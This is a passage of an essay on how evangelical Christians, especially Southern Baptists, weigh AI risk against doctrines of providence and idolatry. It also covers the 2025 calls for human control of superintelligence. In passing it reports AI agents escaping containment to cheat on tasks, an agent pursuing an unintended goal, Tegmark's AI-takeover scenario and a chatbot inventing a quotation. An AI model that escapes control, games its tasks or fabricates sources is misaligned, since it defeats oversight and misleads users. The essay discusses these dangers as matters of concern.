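The 2019 signers also used the verb "usurp," but in a rule against using technology to take away humanity's dominion over creation. The messengers of 2023 stated that God's rule cannot be usurped. People could lose control of AI entirely without God losing anything, so the clause alone does not guarantee that humans will stay in charge.

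Many believers would still take it to mean more. On one reading, providence (God's government of all events) rules out catastrophe, because if God will end the world in his own way, engineers cannot end it by accident. *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk*, an essay on threats to humanity's survival, considers Bible verses that might encourage such confidence. In Psalm 37 the righteous inherit the land and live in it forever, and Jesus tells his followers not to worry about tomorrow. On the other reading, providence rules out only the final defeat of God's purposes, so terrible things may still happen, some through human folly.

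Compelling Truth's *Should Christians be scared of AI?* takes the second view. It teaches that Christians need not fear new technologies because God is sovereign, but that this doesn't mean "great harm may not be in our future". It cites nuclear bombs as an example of damage already done. *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk* goes further. It argues that believers could simply trust God with the long-term future when no single generation had much power over it, but that faith in providence must now coexist with the knowledge that human choices "could even destroy" that future. *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (Riedener, 2021) draws on the theology of Thomas Aquinas to argue for reducing the risk of human extinction from causes that include AI.

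A believer can object that these arguments leave too much to human beings, since providence means that God acts in history and will keep his promises. Like Article 12 of the 2019 statement, this objection gives some reason to doubt that humanity will die out, but no reason to rule out lesser catastrophes.

The Bible warns against stretching God's promises too far. In Jeremiah 7, people in Jerusalem assume the city is safe because God's temple stands in it, and the prophet tells them they are trusting in deceptive words. The Babylonians later destroyed both city and temple. Jews and Christians have concluded that those people mistook what God had promised, not that his purposes failed.

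The resolution's wording also favours the second reading. Messengers who thought providence ruled out disaster would have had little reason to mention dangerous outcomes or ask leaders for the utmost care. Even if they believed that God prevents disasters by prompting people to be careful, that care would still be necessary, and a Christian who neglected it could not use providence as an excuse.

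### The nuclear precedent

Southern Baptists had held this doctrine through an earlier fear of man-made disaster. The Southern Baptist Convention's *Comparison Chart* of the 1925, 1963 and 2000 versions of the confession shows that the sentence about the world's "appropriate end" was added in 1963 and has not changed since. The 1963 version also teaches that God reigns with "providential care" over human history. Its article on the last things cites, among other verses, 2 Peter 3:7, which says the present heavens and earth are kept for fire, so the article did not imply that the world would end gently.

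While that confession was in force, messengers in Atlanta passed a resolution on arms control (Southern Baptist Convention, 1978). They wanted "freedom from the threat of nuclear holocaust", confessed that they had not pursued peace with full commitment, and urged the U.S. government to seek agreements that would slow the arms race. They also asked nations to move money from nuclear weapons to education, medicine and hunger relief.

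Christianity Today's *Peace Causes* reported that at least 400 Baptists then met in Louisville for a conference that the organizers presented as a response to the vote. The conference had the support of President Jimmy Carter, a Southern Baptist, and of W. A. Criswell of Dallas, one of the denomination's best-known conservative preachers. Criswell's support suggests that this fear was not limited to Baptists with a looser view of scripture.

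The Southern Baptist Convention's *Resolution On Peacemaking*, passed after the 1978 vote, urged senators to ratify the then-current Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty. It predicted that without the treaty, an arms race would bring the world "closer to the brink of nuclear holocaust". The Convention's *Resolution On Peace With Justice* (1983) said the arms race was leading towards a holocaust that would be "unimaginably destructive", and expressed hope for eventual nuclear disarmament if each side could fully verify the other's compliance.

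None of these three resolutions cites God's sovereignty as a reason for calm. The messengers did not explain how their fear fitted with the confession, perhaps because they saw no conflict. Their example shows that Southern Baptist teaching on providence does not require confidence that people will avoid catastrophe. It doesn't prove that the doctrine led them to worry, and arms control may have been on the agenda more because a Southern Baptist president was negotiating over these weapons.

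The comparison with AI is imperfect, since a missile does not learn an aim of its own. But an arms race is more than misuse by one wicked person, because governments that each want only to be safe can together create a danger that none of them chose. The messengers of 1978 and 1983 saw this danger clearly enough to ask for treaties and verification, while those of 2023 asked for care and discernment. The doctrine was the same, so the difference probably lies in how dangerous they believed the technology to be. In 1983 people knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, whereas in June 2023 most messengers would have known AI mainly as a chatbot that wrote passable essays.

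### Later national meetings

The next three annual meetings added little about AI. The Southern Baptist Convention's *2024 Annual Meeting* (2024) lists resolutions on war, human embryos and the rights of parents, among other subjects, but none on AI. The first of these, the Southern Baptist Convention's *On Just War and the Pursuit of Peace* (2024), could easily have addressed AI. In it, messengers require armies to distinguish combatants from civilians and to fight with "right intention and love for our enemies". On the messengers' understanding of machines, a weapon that selects its own targets cannot love anyone, so that duty would fall entirely on the people who deploy it. The messengers did not mention the article on AI in warfare that the 2019 signers had written.

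In Dallas a year later, only one of the eight texts in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2025) mentioned AI. Messengers adopted that text, *On Banning Pornography* (2025), and in a single clause called on officials to take "proactive measures to anticipate the effects of AI-generated pornography". They were concerned with simple misuse, in which the software does what its user wants. But they asked officials to act before there were victims, and the same reasoning would apply to harms that no user wants.

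The 2026 meeting in Orlando adopted 11 resolutions, which Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) summarizes. None of the texts in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* for that year mentions AI or autonomous systems by name. The closest is the Convention's *On the Nature and Importance of the Physically Gathered Church in a Digital Age* (2026), which approves of digital technologies as aids to ministry but holds that "such tools must never be confused with the local church itself". It says they cannot replace the personal ministry of pastors and members, and that churches should not offer baptism or the Lord's Supper by "virtual or digitally mediated substitutes".

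Their main concern was people who had watched church online since the pandemic. Jeremy Pierre, a member of the committee, said that it was "dehumanizing to individuals to be separated from each other" (Misner, 2026, *SBC*). The principle would also apply to a chatbot that gives pastoral advice. It resembles the warning about idols because the harm comes from accepting a made thing in place of something God provided. That harm would be the same however reliably the chatbot worked.

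Messengers also made 30 motions from the floor in Orlando. Baptist Press' *Tired of task forces, SBC messengers nix 9 motions requesting task forces* (2026) describes motions on matters such as pastors, trustees, vaccines and alcohol, but none on AI. The absence of AI is only weak evidence of what messengers believed, because a committee with room for about ten subjects may see no need to revisit one that the convention addressed three years earlier. But the 2023 resolution came before most people had used AI agents that could carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the national convention had still not considered such agents when Baptists in Alabama passed their own resolution on AI in November 2026.

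## Evangelical writers who treat AI as an idol

The 2019 signers warned against idolizing AI in part of one article, and the Southern Baptist messengers of 2023 left the warning out. Individual evangelicals have given it far more attention in books, columns and one proposed confession of faith. They argue that people make a thing, credit it with knowledge and power, trust it, and then come to resemble it. Most of these writers also say that AI is only a tool, which raises a difficulty Isaiah did not face, because AI systems speak and act and the carved log in his story could do neither.

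### From the golden calf to the chatbot

A. G. Elrod, who teaches AI ethics in the Netherlands, argues in Christianity Today's *The Silicon Calf* (2025) that people make idols to relieve uncertainty. In Exodus, Moses stays so long on Mount Sinai that the Israelites lose patience and ask his brother Aaron for a god to lead them. Elrod argues that they wanted a god they could see and control, and finds the same longing in the race to build AGI.

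These writers mostly quote technologists to show that people credit AI with divine powers. Elrod cites Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank, who expects AI to become "Super Wisdom", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who predicts that AGI will cure all diseases. WORLD's *A powerful tool, but risky* quotes the longevity campaigner Bryan Johnson: "We are creating God in the form of superintelligence." Johnson's claim is religious, but Hassabis is making a medical prediction that may turn out to be true, and Elrod would accept a cancer treatment that AGI had helped to find. People can expect a great deal from a machine, as patients do from antibiotics, without worshipping it.

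Elrod also says that people who fear that AI will subjugate humanity have their own faith, the counterpart of the utopian one. But a prediction can sound religious and still be correct. Elrod's comparison with the golden calf even gives their fear some support, because it describes AGI as a god that "humans can control", and they doubt that humans will be able to control it.

The third step, trust, needs a careful definition because people rightly trust made things all the time. A pilot flying through cloud, for example, is right to believe her instruments over her own sense of balance. *Image and Artifact*, a proposed confession from June 2026, forbids people to give any system "the trust, the finality, and the submission" that they owe to God. "Finality" is the most useful of these words because it suggests a test of whether anything could lead a person to overrule the machine. The pilot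 passes because she compares her instruments with one another and has trained for instrument failure.

In *Should Christians Use AI to Pray?*, the Bible teacher James Spencer applies to AI the warning in Psalm 115 that people become like their idols. He remembers eating the best hummus of his life at a shop in Jerusalem. AI could have recommended the shop, but only by adding up the reviews of people who had tasted the food. He asks whether people who worship something without a body would grow detached from the world around them. Because AI reflects human thought, he adds, they would also be trapped in a human mind, even if a collective one. Spencer is wise to put most of this as questions, since we can't predict from the psalm which features of an idol its worshippers will acquire.

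### *Image and Artifact*

The blogger behind Theologia et Vita wrote *Image and Artifact* and introduced it in *What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?*, an unsigned post on the blog. The blogger thought evangelical responses to AI had been alarmed or enthusiastic but contained little good theology. *Image and Artifact* has 24 articles of affirmation and denial, modelled on the Chicago Statement on Biblical Inerrancy and its two successors. A council produced those statements, whereas *Image and Artifact* is one person's draft and has no church's authority. The blogger calls it tentative, asks for corrections and concedes that confessions are not the work of one person. It is an unusually careful version of the idol argument, but it is not evidence of what evangelicals in general believe.

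The author holds that "a tool does nothing of itself". On this view, people design AI, deploy it and direct it to goals they have chosen, so talk of what AI does is only shorthand. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility but a poor account of causes, because in the coin experiment nobody chose the goal that the agent pursued.

Article VIII is better. It denies that "the autonomy or the opacity of a system" excuses its makers and users, which assumes that a system can be autonomous and opaque. It holds people answerable to God for the consequences "they foresee or ought to foresee", a milder standard than the 2019 signers' rule for AI weapons. Under Article VIII, a commander whose drone mistakes a wedding party for a convoy is guilty if he should have known it might, and a developer who never tested the drone cannot plead ignorance. Although the author does not mention misalignment,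 the rule gives Christians a reason to look for it before it hurts anyone.

Other passages allow less concern about what AI might do by itself. The author names idolatry and deception as the gravest dangers. Augustine distinguished things people should use from God, whom they should enjoy for his own sake, and the author concludes that a tool "becomes a snare only when" people enjoy or fear it as they should God. If a snare means any danger, "only" is too strong, because the hospital's faulty pneumonia program would endanger patients even if nobody there enjoyed or feared it.

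The treatment of fear causes a similar problem. Article XIV forbids giving a machine the fear that belongs to God, and Article XXIV denies that fear is a fitting attitude towards AI. In the Bible, fearing God means revering and obeying him, which is different from being afraid of danger, as a family is when they smell gas and run out of the house. The author doesn't make this distinction, so a reader could mistake a warning against idolatry for a reason to ignore a safety warning.

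The author might reply that such dangers lie outside the text's purpose. The text distinguishes present systems, an imagined general intelligence, and the claim that a machine could have a mind, and it mainly addresses the last. It leaves engineering to engineers and legislation to legislators. These limits are sensible for a theologian, but they are hard to reconcile with the blog post's claim that Scripture has already answered "in principle, every question artificial intelligence raises".

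In the best-known part of the idol argument, near the end, the author writes that a machine cannot become a god but that people may treat it as one. Most Christians would accept both claims, but neither covers a machine that people cannot stop even though nobody worships it.

### Thacker and Lennox on superintelligence

Jason Thacker, who led the 2019 project, published *The Age of AI* the following year. In *What Does the Bible Say about Technology?*, adapted from the book, he writes of the Fall, "Our tools did not rebel. We did." He calls technology amoral, since a sword is not evil whatever its owner does with it, but he denies that technology is neutral, because it changes people each time they use it. His example is the printing press, which gave ordinary people the Bible and also helped spread pornography.

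Thacker notes that a press needed someone to work it, whereas AI can perform tasks "with or without our involvement". He does not discuss what happens if AI performs the wrong task. According to Baptist Press, he isn't frightened by the possibility that computers will surpass human intelligence. He is more afraid that Christians will believe "the lie that we are nothing more than machines" and expect AI to bring utopia. That fits the status reading of the image of God, but people could still lose their savings or their lives to a machine more intelligent than they are, even if their dignity is safe.

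Thacker's account has spread among evangelicals. Christ Over All's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* quotes his line about amoral technology with approval and cites *God, Technology, and the Christian Life* (2022) by Tony Reinke, another popular evangelical author. It also quotes Isaiah 54:16, where God says that he created both the smith who forges a weapon and "the ravager to destroy". The verse puts the people who make and use weapons under God's rule, and it assumes that a weapon does nothing until someone uses it.

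John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician and defender of Christianity, has changed his position more than Thacker has. He told Mind Matters (2020) that he saw very little reason to think machines would become smarter than people. In a later interview, he said the chance of a superintelligence better than humans in every respect was "very slim" (Mind Matters, 2021). He argued that human intelligence is conscious, and that nobody can build a conscious being without knowing what consciousness is.

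This argument isn't strong. People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, so people can sometimes make things without understanding how they work. And a machine may not need consciousness to outdo human beings. Chess programs beat the best human players, and as far as anyone can tell, they aren't conscious.

By August 2025 Lennox was taking the danger more seriously, though he still thought machines were unlikely ever to be conscious. In a conversation with the writer David Perell, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he said that highly intelligent people in the field feared losing control of advanced systems, and named the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among those warning of danger. When Perell quoted Psalm 115 and called the project "idolatry left and right", Lennox agreed. He described the race for superintelligence as an attempt to make God and be God,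 and contrasted it with the Christian belief that God became human.

Lennox then compared these fears with the Book of Revelation. He retold a scenario by the physicist Max Tegmark in which an AI exploits Amazon's systems, takes over the world's government and makes everyone wear a bracelet that can kill dissenters. It reminded him of the beast in Revelation, without whose mark nobody may buy or sell. The ruler in Lennox's retelling is an AI, but he insisted that the beast is a human being, because Revelation calls 666 the number of a man. His comparison therefore replaces a machine that has escaped control with something closer to a human tyrant who misuses a powerful machine to rule the world.

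In *2084 and the AI Revolution* (2025), a review of the second edition of Lennox's book *2084* for the Center for Pastor Theologians, pastor Nathan Barczi finds a weakness in the book's account of human beings. Lennox often criticizes enthusiasts for claiming that AI handles information better than people do. Barczi points out that this criticism leaves open what would follow if AI caught up, and he wishes Lennox had said more about the soul and about an image of God that does not depend on abilities.

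Other Christian writers grant that superintelligence may come, but compare it with God. *Superintelligence May Be Smart, but it Will Never Be Divine* argues that it would live within time, would not truly know the future, and would therefore "pale in comparison" to an omniscient God. A Christian has every reason to agree, but the comparison does not help anyone judge the danger, because a power can be destructive without being omniscient, as the Babylonian army was when it destroyed Jerusalem. A Baptist ethicist quoted in The Baptist Paper compared AI with humans, which matters more for safety, and saw a "real likelihood" that humans will cease to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet.

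### A tool that feels like a friend

Tim Challies, a Canadian pastor and one of the most widely read evangelical bloggers, is more interested in how a Christian might use AI well. In *Wise and Helpful Ways for Christians To Experiment With AI*, he describes trying the AI services Claude and Perplexity. He is comfortable with AI "as an assistant, but not a substitute", and will not let it write his articles. He doesn't claim to know how capable it will become.

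Challies describes unintended behaviour more concretely than Thacker or Lennox does. Claude made him a Bible reading plan and decorated it with a quotation it had invented and attributed to the nineteenth-century bishop J. C. Ryle. When he let Claude rename the receipts on his computer, he told it never to delete a file and to log every change. He advises readers to back up their files before they try this, "just in case something goes terribly awry". Challies gives no theological reason for these precautions, and they are sensible without one because the program may do something nobody asked for.

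Challies also tells readers not to thank AI or say "please" to it, because it mimics a person so closely. Proclaim & Defend's *Wise and Helpful Ways for Christians To Experiment With AI* (2026) recommends his article and strongly endorses this tip. A Mere Orthodoxy essayist, a self-described avid user of AI, thinks such advice is sound but falls well short. Because Challies wrote in a 2011 book that a technology changes the whole environment in which people live, the essayist is surprised that he now says so little about what chatbots do to their users.

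The essayist locates the problem in the chat format itself, regardless of what the chatbot says. Unlike a calculator, a chatbot seems to wait for its user. It presents an empty box, pauses as if to think, and answers in the first person. People responded to this long before the software was any good. In the 1960s a secretary trying ELIZA, a simple program that turned her sentences back into questions, asked the researcher to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Users told to treat AI "like a tool, not a person" must therefore resist something that designers have built into the product. A writer in Mind Matters (2025) similarly criticizes the "tool trope", arguing that chatbots harm people by feeling like persons.

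The essayist gives the example of Brad Littlejohn, a theologian and careful critic of AI companies, whose request for a tool turned into something like a counselling session he had not sought. Littlejohn had asked Claude for time-management software. When he then asked how to stay focused on his work, Claude replied that he was "trying to solve an anxiety problem with productivity hacks", and he admitted that the diagnosis was accurate.

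The essay's biblical examples also go further than the usual advice to use AI wisely. In Numbers, Moses makes a bronze serpent at God's command, and people bitten by snakes recover when they look at it. Centuries later the Israelites are burning incense to it, and King Hezekiah breaks it in pieces. The essayist thinks AI "might be like that". If so, Christians might one day have to give up AI even if it is useful and nothing is wrong with its design.

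The evidence that chatbots change people is uneven. The essayist cites research in which doctors became more accurate with AI but less accurate without it. This supports the claim that tools reshape their users, but such changes are not in themselves a sign of idolatry, since the doctors presumably relied on the software without worshipping it. Anthropic reports that only 2.9 percent of conversations with Claude are emotional. The essayist answers that the figure measures what people talk about, not the effect of talking to a machine about anything. That may be true, but it also makes the claimed effect hard to test.

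The essayist rejects the idea that a chatbot is a neutral tool, but worries almost entirely about loneliness, dependence and misplaced gratitude. These harms reach users through conversation, whereas an AI system can break into a computer or delete a company's records without forming a relationship with anyone.

### When the idol can act

Spencer is one of the few authors who deal directly with the difference between AI and a wooden idol. He argues that the trouble with ancient idols "had little to do with their capacity" and lay instead in the devotion people gave them. AI speaks, moves and seems to understand, which in his view only makes it "a more persuasive idol". *Image and Artifact* also says that the temptation grows when machines can answer.

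Spencer is right about the devotion but too quick to dismiss the question of what an idol can do. Psalm 115 and Isaiah 44 both mock idols at length for their powerlessness, and Isaiah's carpenter is a fool because the log can't save him. AI, however, can do much of what people ask of it. Lennox calls DeepMind's work on the shapes of proteins "a work of utter genius", and Challies used Claude to find, within seconds, a quotation he only half remembered. A preacher who ridicules AI as deaf and dumb is therefore describing it inaccurately. The ridicule still applies to people who ask AI for things that Christians believe no made thing can give, such as forgiveness or eternal life.

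The warning about trust, by contrast, becomes more serious because an AI system can act. An AI agent in charge of a company's accounts can empty them, whereas a statue in charge of a village's granary can't move the grain. People who hand real power to an AI system may therefore harm neighbours who never trusted it, while the worshipper of a statue mainly harms himself.

Robert Maginnis, a retired army officer at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian advocacy group, made this stronger case in April 2026 in The Washington Stand's *The Moment AI Stopped Being a Tool*. The article discusses Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and shared it with 40 selected companies. Maginnis had once described AI as an instrument that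 serves human objectives, but he now thought this was no longer accurate. He wrote, "A rifle does not decide where to aim. These systems increasingly do."

Maginnis does not think AI is conscious or bears the image of God, but he says it shows something that looks like agency "in operational terms", roughly what engineers mean by goal-directed behaviour. He calls deference to such systems a "more sophisticated form of idolatry", because people are handing over their God-given discernment to a process that even its designers don't fully understand. His example doesn't fully support his conclusion, since finding flaws without step-by-step guidance is different from deciding to look for them. But he shows that an evangelical can deny that AI has moral agency, keep the whole warning about idols and still treat the machine's own behaviour as dangerous.

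He also asks who would answer for an AI attack that crashed a hospital network. The engineer would not have authorized it, the company would point to its settings, and the agency that bought the system would cite its oversight rules. In *Agency in an Age of Agents*, Littlejohn (2026) raises a related fear about self-driving cars and automated judges. He argues that people care less about having a driver who never errs than about knowing whom to blame when one does. *Image and Artifact* insists that "the machine did it" will be no defence before Christ. These positions are compatible, since God may know who was at fault even when no court can find out.

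The New Testament even describes an idol with power. In Revelation 13, a second beast gives breath to an image of the first, so that the image speaks and causes the deaths of those who refuse to worship it. Christians who think of idols only as Isaiah's dead wood have forgotten this passage. The image does what the beasts want, so it is not quite a picture of misalignment, but it is a biblical example of an idol that kills people who never trusted it.

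So the idol argument still applies to machines that act, and in one respect is stronger, but an author who uses the stronger version cannot also maintain that a tool does nothing of itself, except as a statement about blame. AI can also cause harm without being idolized. An engineer who regards an AI agent with complete indifference may still connect it to a power station, where its mistakes will be as dangerous as if the engineer had idolized it.

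### Demons and wills

Some Christians suspect that a hostile will is already at work in AI. Russell Moore discussed this idea with Paul Kingsnorth, a novelist and former pagan who joined the Orthodox Church. The notes for their interview, Christianity Today's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI*, compare the internet to a giant Ouija board and present AI "not as invention, but as invocation". They also include the question of why AI feels "less like a tool and more like a presence". Kingsnorth is not an evangelical, and Moore's interview was not an endorsement, but it brought his view to a largely evangelical audience.

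The idea has a basis in the Bible. Paul tells the Christians of Corinth that an idol is nothing, and two chapters later that pagans offer their sacrifices to demons. On this view, the carved figure is powerless, but a spirit may still use it. Elrod, Spencer and *Image and Artifact* rely on the first claim, and Kingsnorth's position is closer to the second. Someone could consistently believe that AI has no mind or will of its own and fear that it is a tool of demons.

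The interview notes cite as support that AI developers "admit they don't fully understand" their systems, and ask whether people have been summoning something they cannot control. That lack of understanding is a good reason to test the systems, but it is not evidence of a spirit. The question sounds much like a warning about loss of control, but the practical advice would be very different. A Christian who suspects a demon will pray or refuse to use the machine, while an engineer who suspects that a system has learned the wrong goal will test it in new conditions and change its training.

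Thacker's account of sinful users differs greatly from Kingsnorth's account of dark powers, but both trace the danger to a will that has turned against God. The agent in the coin experiment went wrong even though it had no such will.

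## Evangelical calls in 2025 to keep AI under human control

In 2025 several evangelical leaders asked for limits on which AI systems companies build, as well as on how people use them. In May, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump about machines that nobody can control. In October, Moore joined Christian and Jewish leaders in Rome who declared that AI must remain a tool. They treated loss of control as a danger in its own right, though some of their wording closely resembled that of AI researchers who had been looking for religious allies.

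### The letter to President Trump

Moore leads the Congress of Christian Leaders and founded a public relations firm, and Rodriguez heads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Moore served on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign and that Rodriguez spoke at the 2017 inauguration. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, hosts their 21 May letter online as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). Other signers include Tim Clinton of the American Association of Christian Counselors and Doug Clay, general superintendent of the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination.

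The signers want the country to move quickly on AI tools for medicine and other practical work, but to stay away from "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Elsewhere, they hope the government will stop "nefarious actors" from using AI to do harm. In an interview for The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*, Moore also listed the weaponization of AI "by certain actors" and the threat of "uncontrollable machines" as different risks.

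The signers do not explain why such machines would be hard to control, and they never mention misalignment. They also do not mention idols or the image of God. Their warning does not depend on either doctrine, since anyone might object to a powerful machine that nobody can stop.

Their request is modest. They ask Trump to have a new advisory council or an existing body consider what AI "SHOULD do" as well as what it can do. They do not ask for a ban or a law, and they insist that America win the AI race: "There is no alternative. We must win." Moore called himself "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist" in the same interview. He complained that "bad, paranoid policy" had stopped nuclear power in the United States for 30 years, and he did not want the same to happen to AI.

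In practice, a country's race to build AI tools overlaps with work on uncontrollable machines, even though it could in principle pursue only the tools. A more capable general model can be both a better research assistant and a better basis for an autonomous agent. The signers say that victory must not come "at any cost", but they don't say what the president should do if a rival seemed likely to win by building the machine they fear.

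Even so, the letter went against the president's policy. Perrigo writes that many advisers on the White House AI team dismissed the idea that AI might escape human control, and that David Sacks, who led Trump's AI policy, had warned that regulation would endanger America's position in the AI race.

The signers told Trump that divine providence had made him the world's leader "to also guide AI", and that God had positioned him for "such a time as this". The last phrase comes from the Book of Esther, in which Mordecai urges Queen Esther to plead with the king for the lives of the Jews. He is sure that deliverance will come from somewhere, but warns her that she and her family will perish if she keeps silent. The story supports the view that people must still act to prevent a disaster even though God rules. The 2019 signers had cited God's sovereignty as a reason not to fear new technology,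 whereas Moore and Rodriguez used it to press a president to act.

### The Rome statement

Five months later, about 40 religious leaders, scholars and technologists met for two days at a summit on AI ethics in Rome. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) has photographs of participants signing a joint statement on 22 October. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* gives the date as 23 October, probably by mistake. The evangelical signers included Moore; Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals; and Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, who had also signed the 2019 statement.

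The signers set out five principles for AI: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. The National Association of Evangelicals calls the document the Rome Call for AI Ethics, but that is the name of the Vatican's 2020 text, which the 2025 signers cite.

Most of the evangelicals' specific requests concern developers. They want AI systems to be independently evaluated, to cite their sources and to state their limitations. They also ask for protection for children and other vulnerable people, and for safeguards against AI replacing human relationships or spiritual authorities. Independent evaluation is the request most relevant to misalignment, because an outside tester may find behaviour that the developer neither intended nor noticed.

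The signers say that governments, companies and believers share a duty to keep AI "secure, safe, ethical, and under human control", but they are less specific about governments. One signer, Kristine Torjesen, president of the Christian science organization BioLogos, later went further in her own article. According to Christian Daily, she asked states not to use AI to surveil their citizens and called for an international ban on AI that wages war autonomously.

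Participants at the summit rejected the argument that AI is like earlier technologies that people feared and then got used to. They said that most technologies are more neutral than AI, whose designers are not neutral. Tyler Deaton, whose American Security Foundation sponsored the meeting, gave an example that the designers' values do not explain. He said that AI had shown antisemitism and that its designers said they did not know why. Deaton was defending religious freedom, and he worried that a model could just as easily become anti-Christian.

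Participants agreed to support a test for this problem. Computer scientists at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities would question AI programs and measure how accurately the answers reflected religious faiths. Deaton imagined letter grades and expected many current models to get an F. Such a test could reveal unintentional bias, but finding out whether a model would resist being switched off takes a different kind of test.

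### A tool that must remain one

Before discussing control, the signers write that people must "refuse to idolize or worship AI, no matter its achievements". They then turn to companies racing to build AI "that moves beyond tools to build superintelligence", which they define as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They say nobody should build superintelligence until "we agree it is safe, controllable" and the public at large wants it. In their view, AI can "truly serve humanity" only "by remaining a tool for humans".

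The 2019 statement described every AI that anyone would ever create as a tool. The signers in Rome demanded that AI remain a tool because they thought it could stop being one.

Salguero signed both texts, and he could have done so without changing his mind. The 2019 signers called AI a tool mainly to deny that it has moral agency, while the Rome signers were more concerned with whether people control it. A machine can lack moral agency and still be out of control, as a runaway train is. A Christian can therefore believe that a superintelligence would be incapable of sin and still want to stop a company from building one.

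The 2019 signers also made demands, but mostly about authority and use. For example, they denied that people should delegate government to AI. The Rome signers object earlier, when an uncontrollable system is built. A company that built one and kept it in a locked laboratory would cross their red line even if it had delegated nothing to the system. Their rule is better suited to a danger that might begin before anyone uses the system.

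The red line and the sentence about tools are not fully consistent. The signers would allow superintelligence once people agreed that it was safe and wanted it. But if superintelligence is no longer a tool, and only a tool can truly serve humanity, then even a safe superintelligence could not. The signers probably meant that a superintelligence under reliable human control would count as a tool again. On that reading, they object to the lack of control, not to superhuman ability.

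The red line also applies only to systems that outperform all humans at most cognitive work, but a system can escape control without being that capable. The agents that Bengio described to the UN Security Council in 2026, for example, did not need that level of ability to escape containment so they could cheat on their tasks. The signers' general call for human control covers such agents, but it gives developers no rule about when to stop.

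It is hard to tell how much the red line mattered to the people who signed. The National Association of Evangelicals' summary lists the five principles and several requests but omits the red line. *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*, its account of a 2026 follow-up meeting, omits it too. Participants in Athens reaffirmed the statement and launched Moral Compass, a programme to bring religious and technical communities together, train leaders and measure how well AI systems match ethical and religious values.

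In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, a Wall Street Journal column, Kim (2026) wrote that regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake". A prohibition on superintelligence is a brake, though only on one kind of AI. But Kim had endorsed such a prohibition in another text, so he almost certainly noticed the red line when he signed in Rome.

### Where the ideas came from

The Future of Life Institute organized the other text, the Statement on Superintelligence, and released it on the day of the Rome signing, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Moore and Kim as the evangelical leaders among the signers, who also include Bengio,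 Hinton and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

Moore repeated the central sentence of his letter to Trump and added that creating superintelligent machines would be unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". This was a stronger position than in May, when he had asked only for a council. Kim wrote that people should not "rush to build machines and mechanisms we cannot control".

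A similar pair of conditions had appeared in September in *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal to Pope Leo XIV from a working group at the Vatican. The Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* recounts that Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the pope on AI, assembled the group, which included Bengio, Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the institute's president, Max Tegmark. The three texts differ mainly in who must be satisfied that superintelligence is safe.

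| Text in 2025 | Condition on safety | Condition on public support |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to Pope Leo XIV, 12 September | Broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable | Clear and broad public consent |
| Rome statement, 22 October | "We agree" that superintelligence is safe and controllable | The broader public desires it |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 22 October | Broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable | Strong public buy-in |

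The September appeal from Rome has the vaguest wording, since "we" might mean the signers, their governments or the human race, but it is the clearest about moral agency. It states that only humans have moral and legal agency, and that AI systems "are and must remain legal objects, never subjects". It also calls for a ban on uncontrollable superintelligence, which shows that researchers worried about loss of control can deny moral agency to machines as firmly as Baptists do.

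Benanti may have carried the idea from one text to another, since he also helped open the Rome summit and signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but this is a guess. The Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025) credits the American Security Foundation with organizing both the Rome event and the statement, but names no drafter. Deaton told Deseret News that atheists help fund the foundation because they also want AI models without bias for or against religion.

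The evidence about the May letter is more direct. Perrigo writes that representatives of the Future of Life Institute shared it with journalists. Moore launched it at a conference in Washington, where a member of the institute's staff moderated a panel with him and Tegmark. Seven months earlier, at the Vatican, Tegmark had urged the Catholic Church to draw a clear line between AI tools that help humanity and the pursuit of a "digital god" that people could lose control of. The institute was therefore already promoting the letter's main distinction to churches.

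Neither Perrigo nor the institute identifies who drafted the letter, and parts of it don't sound like the institute. Tegmark says that Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, so he probably didn't suggest telling the president that America must win the AI race. The praise for Trump also sounds much more like Moore and Rodriguez.

These texts are good evidence that prominent evangelicals found the researchers' fear compatible with their faith. Because the warning was borrowed from experts, the texts are only weak evidence that evangelical theology led them to it. Borrowing the warning does not make it insincere. The Southern Baptists who asked for arms control in 1978 were also taking up an idea that others had developed.

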